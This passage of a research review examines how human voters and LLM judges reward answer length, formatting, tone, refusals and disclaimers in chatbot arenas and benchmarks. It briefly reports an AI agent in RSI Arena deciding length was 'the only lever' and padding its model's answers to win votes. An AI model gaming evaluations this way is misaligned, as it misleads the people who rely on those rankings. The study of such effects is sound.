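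Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text helps voters find the main points when they have little else to go on. After several messages, voters also know which model follows instructions and takes corrections. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may be different people with different questions. The coefficient for bold text may also fall in longer conversations because bold phrases are counted over the whole conversation, and ten extra ones are harder to notice across five messages than in one. But length is counted the same way, and its coefficient didn't fall nearly as much.

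Length mattered much more among short answers than among long ones. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Voters apparently penalise an answer for being too short far more than they reward one for being long.

Voters also favored formatting more when it suited the task. Code blocks had almost no effect on average, but they were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keyword and left a third of them unsorted. Bold text was associated with higher odds in all 14 subjects they examined, from 15% higher in education to 64% higher in politics and government.

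### Results from other arenas

Huang and colleagues re-estimated the Arena's four style coefficients in October 2026 on a much smaller set of votes. In their RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and conference attendees and online visitors compared the assistants blind. The agents then received the votes on their own models and trained for three more days before a second round of voting. Brackets show 95% intervals.

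| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

In an otherwise even contest, a lead of one standard deviation in length gives a 54% chance of winning in the first round and 60% in the second. This difference isn't good evidence that voters came to care more about length within a fortnight, because the two intervals overlap and both include (the second only just) the coefficient of 0.249 that LMSYS estimated in 2024. The estimated effect of bold text disappeared in the second round. The combined effect of all four features changed less. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all of them would win 66% of the time by the first set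 of coefficients and 67% by the second. With around a thousand votes, a regression can detect that voters like long, formatted answers, but it can't reliably separate the effect of each feature.

In the raw counts from the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

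The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, describes a chat application that collects votes during ordinary conversations. It occasionally shows a user two unnamed answers, one from the model they were already talking to and one from a challenger. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, because Google's models wrote the longest answers. Adjusting for Markdown, the markup that produces headers and bold text, moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. o3 often answered in plain text, so voters had been comparing it with rivals whose answers were more visually appealing.

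Scale AI also included each answer's loading time in its regression and found that users preferred the slower answer, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but also that the regression may have missed something else that slow answers have in common. The same doubt applies to its coefficients for length and formatting, which come from the same regression.

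Tone may matter as well. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, Arena had a Gemini model label the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale, then added the labels and the number of emoji to style control. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to "roast" them and prefer replies that do. With tone and emoji in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose. Two weeks earlier, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena had said that this version of Llama was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

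Those win rates are raw, and a cheerful reply may come from a better model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) does more to separate the effect of tone from that of model quality. It uses 128,317 English-language Arena votes from mid-2024 and from spring and summer 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The regression includes that score, thirteen features of the answer and a term for each of 105 models. With the other factors held fixed, a positive tone barely sways the average voter, giving an answer about a 51% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Using lists, headers or bold text gives no more than a 52% chance in each case.

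When two answers are equally accurate and come from equally popular models, one that is a standard deviation longer still wins 60% of the time. Four-fifths of the answers in the data have between 81 and 1,700 tokens, which suggests that one standard deviation means roughly three times as long. Tripling the length therefore helps slightly more than fixing smaller errors, since an answer with a perfect accuracy score beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time. Fixing bigger errors helps much more, as an answer scoring 7 beats one scoring 3 in 73% of cases. Mistakes by the scoring model probably make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

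### Which coefficients can be compared

These regressions all report the effect of "one standard deviation" of length, but they mean different things by it.

| Votes | How length enters the regression | Chance of winning an even contest when one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | Difference as a share of the combined length | 56% |
| RSI Arena, 2026 | Difference as a share of the combined length | 54%, then 60% |
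| Arena, 2024 and 2025, accuracy held fixed | Logarithm of the length | 60% |
| Compar:IA, 2026 release | Difference in tokens | 52% |

The 52% for Compar:IA does not mean that French voters care less about length. Its regression fits a straight line to plain differences in token count, whereas the Arena's formula assumes that voters respond to proportional differences. If they do, the Compar:IA regression will miss part of the effect of length and may attribute some of it to features such as bold text. It also includes the type-token ratio, which none of the other regressions do. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against comparing their numbers with the Arena's. Scale also uses plain differences, so the same caution applies to its results.

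Even the first two rows are only roughly comparable, because the formula they share uses each arena's own standard deviation. In the first round of RSI Arena, one model's median answer had 61 tokens and another's had 523, so a standard deviation there may well represent a bigger difference in length than it did among the Arena's commercial models.

### Voters who want something else

Some voters' preferences are the opposite of the average voter's. Fradkin and colleagues let tastes vary between voters by assuming that each coefficient follows a normal distribution, and they estimated its mean and standard deviation. For length, the mean is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.30 on the log-odds scale, which implies that about 9% of voters prefer the shorter answer. For emoji, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.99, which implies that 46% of voters dislike them. The average voter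 is close to indifferent about emoji because these voters nearly offset those who like them. For tables, the share who dislike them is 42%.

These shares depend on the bell curve, and the analysis doesn't link votes to individual voters. It therefore can't distinguish one person whose preferred length varies from two people with different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also find that the longer answer's chance of being preferred rises from 60% to 66% on some kinds of prompt.

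Following the same people over several conversations can show whether their preference for length is lasting or depends on what they need at the time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this with PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants stated their priorities and then rated up to four answers to each of their prompts on a 1–100 scale. Participants differed stably in how much they rewarded length. Those who complained in written feedback that answers were too long rewarded length less in their ratings, even when they had made the complaint in an earlier conversation. But a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate any individual's taste precisely. Adding personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the average participant improved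 them by 1.11.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, draw the much stronger conclusion that the public leaderboard is actively misleading for most users. They computed a separate ranking of models for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each ranking with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

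The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The dataset's 20 models make 190 possible pairs, but the average user in the sample sent only 59 different prompts. With so few votes, even a user with perfectly average tastes would produce an erratic ranking. When Gârbacea and colleagues scored the same votes with Elo, a method from chess that starts every model at the same rating and adjusts it after each contest, the average correlation was 0.43. The users' tastes were the same in both calculations, so the scoring method must account for much of the gap. A fair test would simulate 115 users who all share the average taste, give them as many votes as the real users, and measure how much their rankings vary. The study also doesn't measure users' taste for length or formatting, so a user's unusual ranking could reflect the topics they ask about.

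### Swayed by presentation, or reading it as a sign of quality?

These findings could mean that presentation sways voters. The Arena votes fit this explanation fairly well, because longer answers keep their advantage when judged accuracy is the same. The advantage of bold text fades over longer conversations, which also fits if voters who know more about the models rely less on appearances. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language tracked people's ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities those people had said they wanted. Some of the AI agents in RSI Arena interpreted the votes the same way. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to make its model write more.

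On the other reading, presentation goes along with qualities readers have good reason to want, such as completeness and ease of use. Accuracy scores don't settle the matter, because a correct answer can still leave out half of what the person needed. Length helps a lot among short answers and hardly at all among long ones, as one would expect if people were looking for a complete answer. Formatting can also help directly. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials and made the work feel easier. Those studies tested learning rather than choices between chatbots, but finding the relevant line in a long reply is a similar task.

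In the RSI Arena, the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gave the shortest answers of the first round, with a median of 61 tokens, and came last. In the second round its median was 508 tokens, and its deficit against NVIDIA's own version of the model shrank from 207 rating points to 35. It is hard to tell why, because these ratings are style-controlled, so the regression had already subtracted the average value of extra length. The longer answers may really have been better, which is plausible given how short the old ones were, or the adjustment may have been too small for such an extreme case. The model's benchmark scores barely moved. Length alone can't explain the ratings in that arena, however, because the model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's.

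Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear sign that adjusting for presentation brings a ranking closer to capability benchmarks, as it should if presentation were mostly a distraction. They compared rankings with the Epoch index and six other benchmarks. On all seven, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with the benchmark than the raw ranking. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered the agreement on six of the seven. With only 10 to 38 models in each comparison, none of the differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings is statistically clear. The Epoch comparison also lacks GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose positions changed most on the live table. In addition, benchmarks give credit for correct final answers and may not measure how clearly a response explains them.

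Both readings can be true, of different voters or of the same voter on different questions. On present evidence, very short answers probably lose mainly because they are incomplete. Voters probably also favor bold text, and length beyond what a complete answer needs, partly for appearance, though nobody has measured how much.

### What the Arena's change of default settled

The Arena made style control its default in May 2025, so the style-controlled ranking is the one most people see. This also weakened the incentive to pad answers, because a model that pads every answer still wins extra votes, but its published score excludes roughly the average value of the padding. LMArena's relaunch announcement that month, *The Future of AI Reliability*, describes the feature as showing preferences with style and formatting "filtered". The regression can't separate style that cleanly, because it may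 also subtract quality that goes along with length, and it doesn't adjust for anything its four counts miss, such as tone or word choice.

The change also didn't show that one set of coefficients suits every kind of question. In August 2025 the Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers that draw on web searches and, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied the difference. Zilinskas and colleagues would prefer to publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see how much a model's rank depends on the adjustment.

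## Do LLM judges reward length and formatting more than people do?

Most of the LLM judges that researchers have compared directly with people favour formatting more than people do. Whether they also favour length more depends on the judge and on what the extra words contain. Some older and smaller judges reward padding, while several judges from 2026 penalise it. Much of the evidence comes from tests without human raters, so it can't show whether judges differ from people.

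### A word limit for news summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then compared every pair of summaries in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

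To remove this difference, the researchers limited each summary to a tenth of its article's length. Asking for a word count wasn't enough, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. So a program counted the words, gave the model the difference and requested revisions until the summary fitted. Among the revised summaries, the longer one won 57% of decided pairs, and winners were longer by about one word. One word can hardly explain the remaining preference, which probably has more to do with content. Content may also explain some of the original 74%, because a longer summary has room for another fact.

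When the two summaries were nearly equal in length and the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the result in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Most judges favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't tell which summary is better. The judges may have relied on length in the same way with the first drafts.

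To make the judges less sensitive to order, the researchers let them answer "equal" and had them analyse both summaries in writing before each verdict. The judges gave separate verdicts on four criteria, such as informativeness and fluency. The two changes cut the share of verdicts that depended on order by 44% to 65%, compared with judging each criterion without them. The gain was less uniform compared with simply asking which summary is better. When the article came first, the share for GPT-4o-mini rose from 28% to 36%.

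Much of the improvement also comes from judges answering "equal", which is consistent but doesn't rank the answers. They answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%.

The study by Zarei and colleagues has no human ratings, so it can't show whether LLM judges favor length more than people do. It cites earlier research in which people also rated longer summaries more highly.

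### The same answer in Markdown and in prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared LLM judges with people on a small scale. A language model answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared the versions between April and June 2025. For 30 of the pairs, Soumik and one volunteer also chose the version they would rather read and use.

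| Rater | Chose Markdown | Chose prose | Chose neither | Markdown's share of decided verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did. Llama's gap is the smallest of the four only because it left so many pairs undecided. When it picked a version, it almost always picked Markdown. GPT-4o's share of decided verdicts matches the human share.

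Two people can't represent readers in general, and these two agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. One of them was Soumik, and it was obvious which version had the Markdown even with the order shuffled. But the upper end of the margin of error for the human figure is 70%, which is still below the rates for Claude and both Gemini models. The result also points the same way as the comparison by Maia Polo and colleagues, in which six judges rewarded bold text more than Arena voters did.

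LLM judges and people may also prefer Markdown for different reasons. The two people saw rendered headings and bullet points, which make a page easier to scan. An LLM judge normally receives Markdown as raw text, including the asterisks and hash signs, so a visually clearer page can't explain its preference.

The preference varied with the topic. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time, while on creative writing Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o tended to prefer prose. Soumik suggests that the judges may favour Markdown in technical answers because structure makes those answers better. Humans rated only about six pairs per topic, which is too few to check this.

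Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict weakened its preference for Markdown but didn't remove it. Across all 50 questions, Markdown's lead over prose fell from 76 to 60 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 for Claude. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting the answers is probably safer, because judges don't reliably follow such instructions, as the length tests below show.

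### Near-unanimous judges and divided readers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English and psychology gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models' stories, while an LLM judge preferred those stories in 59 of the 60 pairs.

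Part of this contrast comes from how the judge picks a winner. It scores each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average wins, however small the margin. A slight but consistent preference can therefore decide almost every pair. In the DeepSeek pairs, R1 won 19 of 20 with an average lead of only 0.21 points. Two students picked the same story only 52% of the time, so there was hardly any shared preference among them for a judge to match.

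In the DeepSeek pairs, the judge and the students differed in which model they preferred, not just in how strongly. The judge favored R1, while the students gave it only 43% of their votes, although with so few students this could be chance.

Sentence length explains some of the judge's scores. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher on most qualities, and the correlation between sentence length and engagement was −0.70. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the students also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so this preference wasn't unique to the judge. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, because those two models wrote sentences of similar length.

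The researchers had first checked their judge on an earlier collection of stories, where its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's average ratings. That collection included stories by much weaker models, so the differences in quality were large. Because the newer stories were closer in quality, the earlier agreement was weak evidence of how the judge would behave on them.

### Moving the feature from one answer to the other

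*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* separates length and formatting from quality in a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, published in March 2026. It starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. A language model then rewrites both, for example by shortening the better answer and lengthening the worse one, or by moving the attractive formatting to the worse one. The benchmark counts how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong after the rewriting.

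| Judge | Overturned by length | Overturned by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Auto-J-13B, a model trained for judging | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model | 21.4% | 50.2% |

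Length usually affected the verdicts of stronger general-purpose models less than those of weaker ones, and training a model specifically to judge did not reliably reduce this effect. Formatting reversed more verdicts than length did in six of the seven reward models tested.

Rewriting can also damage the better answer. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every rewritten pair and kept only those where it still agreed with the original human preference. For length, 291 of 500 pairs passed, fewer than for any other feature. Either the rewriting often changed which answer was better, or the added length misled Gemini too. In that case, the filter discarded some of the hardest pairs and the rates in the table are too low. The human preferences are for the original pairs, so the table doesn't show how many people would also have changed their minds after the rewriting.

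The benchmark always gives the feature that might sway a judge to the worse answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) shows why this matters, using 500 maths and science questions that each have two correct answers, one clearer than the other. The researchers padded one of the two answers with redundant sentences and measured how much more often the verdict changed than when a judge received the same prompt again.

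Padding the worse answer changed 16% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts, but at most 3% for each of the five judges from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Padding the better answer changed 10% to 19% of the 2026 judges' verdicts, because they switched to the unpadded answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answer in both cases. All six judges had instructions to ignore length.

The judges' dislike of padding may be reasonable. A reader might also prefer a slightly less clear answer to one that repeats itself, but the study has no human votes to test this. The usual complaint that LLM judges reward padding doesn't apply to these five judges.

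JudgeBiasBench added training pairs in which the worse answer had a feature that tends to sway judges. For a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, training with these pairs cut the share of correct verdicts overturned, averaged over twelve kinds of bias, from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without them cut it only to 20.7%. Training a judge to resist a feature can also make it penalize that feature.

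A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B also improved, but it was right on 80.5% of the altered pairs and only 75.5% of the originals, although the alterations should have made the task harder. The model may have learned to treat features such as extra length or bold text as signs of a worse answer. It could score well this way because the worse answer usually has these features in both the added training pairs and the test. If so, the model would also mark down a good answer that happened to be long.

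### What the task contributes

Some LLM judges don't consistently give longer answers higher scores. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B rate open-ended answers about polymers from 1 to 7. Among models with different writing styles, the more verbose ones did not get steadily higher scores.

This is weak evidence that the judge ignored length, because the models also differed in chemistry knowledge. A model that produces rambling answers because it lacks that knowledge would score low even if the judge favored long answers.

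Soumik's second set of pairs comes closer to isolating length. In 25 of them, a complete answer faced a copy cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. In another 50 pairs, a language model had tried to expand a short answer without adding facts. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the longer version more often than the shorter one, by 44 and 40 percentage points. GPT-4o was nearly indifferent, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. (In 16 of these 50 pairs the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one.)

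The results probably differ partly because of what the extra words contain. All of these judges reward length that makes an answer more complete, and only some reward filler. The news summaries are closer to the first case, because a few more words can add another finding from the article. People would have good reason to prefer the longer summary too.

A second reason may be that some answers are easier for the judge to check. *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how Sphinx, a documentation tool, implements one of its extensions. A good answer has to identify the function that connects the extension to the rest of the program. If the judge knows which function that is, extra paragraphs won't make up for leaving it out. A short story has no such fact to check, so style has more room to affect the score.

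Presentation probably also has more influence when the answers are close in quality. A judge can easily reject an answer that is plainly wrong, but when two summaries are almost equally good, any other difference between them can decide the verdict, as order did for the news summaries. None of these studies varies all three features of the task separately, so the relative importance of the features is unknown.

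### How AlpacaEval corrected for length

Developers noticed the problem early because it distorted a popular benchmark. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate, which a developer could raise by making the model write more.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The chance that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x is

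P(m wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x).

The first two terms are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers to this instruction, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so extra words matter less as the gap grows. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the two ψs describe how difficulty affects the performance of the model and the baseline.

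After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted chances of winning over all instructions. This estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

For example, a model might have a 60% chance of winning on an instruction where its answer is one standard deviation longer, with a length coefficient φ_m of 0.5 (an invented value). The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, and length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.381. Removing that contribution leaves log-odds of 0.024, or a 50.6% chance, so nearly all of the model's apparent lead came from length.

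The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

That rise makes sense if the judge liked length much more than Arena voters did, even though the voters also like long answers and their rankings at the time had no style control. Suppose a standard deviation of extra length added 0.6 to the judge's log-odds (again an invented value) and about 0.25 to the voters', close to the Arena's coefficient for 2024. Setting the judge's preference to zero would reduce the gap between them from 0.35 to 0.25, while setting it to 0.25 would remove the gap. So the better correlation doesn't show that zero is the right amount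 of credit for length, even if human preferences are the standard.

### Is agreement with human votes the right test?

Dubois and colleagues treated the higher correlation with the Arena as evidence that their correction worked. This is reasonable if the judge is meant to predict votes, but if it is meant to find the better answer, agreement with voters can mislead because the judge and the voters may make the same mistakes.

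An early experiment suggests that they do. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, gave people and LLM judges answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of one overall verdict. This improved the LLM judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. Asking for separate ratings could therefore make an LLM judge more accurate while lowering its agreement with crowd workers.

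*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and benchmarks of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety. A correction that raises agreement with the Arena might not fix this problem. However, the benchmarks may not measure clarity, which a judge could reasonably reward.

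Soumik's tests of debiasing methods show that a judge's agreement with human labels can rise while a bias gets worse. The most successful method on MT-Bench combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second verdict with the order of the answers swapped. The table shows the method's effect on agreement and on the judge's preference for the longer answer in the 50 expanded pairs. A positive preference means the judge picked the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

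| Judge | Agreement with people, before and after | Preference for the longer answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | −12 → +14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | +24 → +36 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | +44 → +56 points |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | −4 → +28 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | +40 → +32 points |

The three judges whose agreement rose most also came to favour the longer answer more. With 50 pairs, the estimate of each shift is imprecise, and the method may have improved the judges in other ways. But measuring only agreement would have missed the shift towards longer answers. The method also slightly increased Claude's preference for Markdown, from 68 to 73 points.

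The same method can make a judge less accurate when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a superficially appealing one, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. The method records a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changes the winner, and LLMBar counts every tie as an error. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap raised Llama's accuracy to 70.5% and Claude's from 74% to 87%.

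How much a judge should reward length therefore depends on what it is used for. A judge used to forecast Arena votes should reward length about as much as the voters do. Matching the voters is riskier if the judge's verdicts will be used to train another model, because that model can learn to write the padding that voters and judge both reward.

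## How do people judge refusals and disclaimers?

Arena voters penalised refusals far more than they rewarded length or formatting. In the votes that Pasch analysed, ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time. Disclaimers had a much smaller effect than refusals. An experiment suggests that people mind a refusal less when it gives a reason, and mind a vague answer less than any open refusal.

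### Refusals in the Arena

Pasch's first study appeared in January 2025 and was revised in May. It starts from 57,477 Arena contests and keeps the 49,938 in which the voter sent a single prompt, because people in longer conversations may rephrase a request to get around a refusal.

Pasch looked for refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", which turned up about 6,700 contests. Pasch labelled both answers in 1,750 of these by hand and used the 3,500 labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often use to sort text. The classifier was correct on 88% of the answers held back for testing, compared with 72% to 80% for simpler methods based on word counts.

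| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against ordinary answers | Change in win rate, from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% | −7.3 points |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% | −9.8 points |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | – | −21.4 points |
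| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% | −37.5 points |

The regression uses the variables described earlier, plus a term for each model.

Because the regression is linear, it can predict impossible win rates. Ordinary answers win 36% of the time, and an ethical refusal subtracts 37.5 points, which gives a win rate below zero. Facing an ethical refusal adds 30.5 points, so when both answers refuse, the regression predicts that each wins about 29% of the time (36 − 37.5 + 30.5) and that they tie 42% of the time. Two refusals of the same prompt probably tie more often than that, which may inflate the estimated penalty.

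The raw rates give a more believable figure. About 31% of comparisons between two ordinary answers are ties, so each side wins roughly 35% of the time. An ethical refusal wins 4% of the time against ordinary answers, a drop of about 30 points.

Weak models don't seem to explain the penalty. Pasch's second study, which uses the same votes without the model terms, estimated the penalty at 32 points, so adding those terms raised it. Part of the rise probably comes from length. With the model terms included, an extra standard deviation of length adds 8 points instead of 11, so shortness accounts for less of refusals' poor record.

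Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they sound moralising or patronising. Another possible reason is that ethical refusals compete against better answers. In Pasch's example of a technical refusal, a model declines to give the current gold price because it has no live data. A competing model without live data can only guess, and a voter may reasonably prefer the refusal to a made-up price. When a model refuses on ethical grounds, the competing model can often do the task, so the refusal loses to a useful answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people two refusals of the same prompt that differ only in their reasons.

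All of these results depend on one person's labels. As a check, Pasch had GPT-4 Turbo label the same 3,500 answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.67, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pasch then reviewed 50 of the disagreements and sided with the original label in 49. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes were obvious, such as labeling "Yes, I can bench press 100 pounds" a refusal, but an independent reviewer would have made the check more convincing.

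The classifier's 88% accuracy comes from contests that Pasch had selected for their refusal phrases, so its accuracy on the other 43,000 is unknown. The low win rate does limit how many ordinary answers it could have mistaken for ethical refusals. Suppose that real ethical refusals never beat ordinary answers, and that the mistaken cases won at the usual 35%. The mistaken cases would then have to make up about one in nine of the supposed refusals to produce the observed 4% win rate. The true share is presumably lower, and removing these cases would make the penalty larger.

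### Disclaimers and their opponents

Answers with ethical disclaimers won 38% of their comparisons, slightly more than ordinary answers did, but they won only 27% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. Their overall win rate is higher because they were often compared with refusals. A prompt that leads one model to add a warning may lead another to refuse, and people usually prefer a warning followed by an answer to no answer.

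For example, if 70% of the disclaimers' comparisons were against ordinary answers (an invented share), the disclaimers would have had to win about 64% of the rest to win 38% overall. In the padlock example, the answer that condemns burglary and then recommends bolt cutters would probably beat either refusal and lose to the plain recommendation.

An ordinary answer beats another ordinary answer 35% of the time. The win rate is about 8 points lower for answers with an ethical disclaimer and about 10 points lower for those with a technical one. The regression gives similar estimates for both gaps.

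The result for ethical disclaimers is less certain because they are rare. Only about 100 of the 3,500 hand-labelled answers were ethical disclaimers, and about 20 of those would have been in the test set, so the overall accuracy of 88% is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects them. The classifier also read at most 512 tokens of prompt and answer together, so it could not detect a disclaimer near the end of a long answer.

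A lower win rate doesn't prove that the disclaimer itself reduces an answer's votes. One of Pasch's examples is an answer with a disclaimer that Real Madrid's line-up for the weekend is uncertain, followed by a possible line-up. A model that adds such a disclaimer may also be less accurate about football, in which case deleting the disclaimer wouldn't improve its answer.

Experiments can avoid this problem by varying the disclaimer separately from the rest of the text. Three sets of experiments found little or no effect. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly change how much people trusted the source or believed the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

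In three experiments reported in *Always Check Important Information!*, the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived AI-generated scientific information. In *As a Large Language Model*, 800 people evaluated an exchange between a user and ChatGPT, with or without the phrase in the title. The phrase made only a slight difference to their evaluations, and that difference depended on whether the topic was technical.

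In these experiments, people evaluated material on its own, whereas Arena voters compare two answers. A reader who wouldn't rate an answer lower for having a disclaimer might still pick the version without one when shown both. The sunscreen disclaimer was also about the chatbot's reliability, while a moral warning implies something about the person asking and could well annoy people more.

In the first study, Pasch mentions a separate study of disclaimers but omits the reference to keep the manuscript anonymous. The dblp list of Stefan Pasch's publications, updated in November 2025, and the CSAuthors list, which runs to April 2026, include no paper on that subject. Pasch may not have published it.

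### Longer refusals

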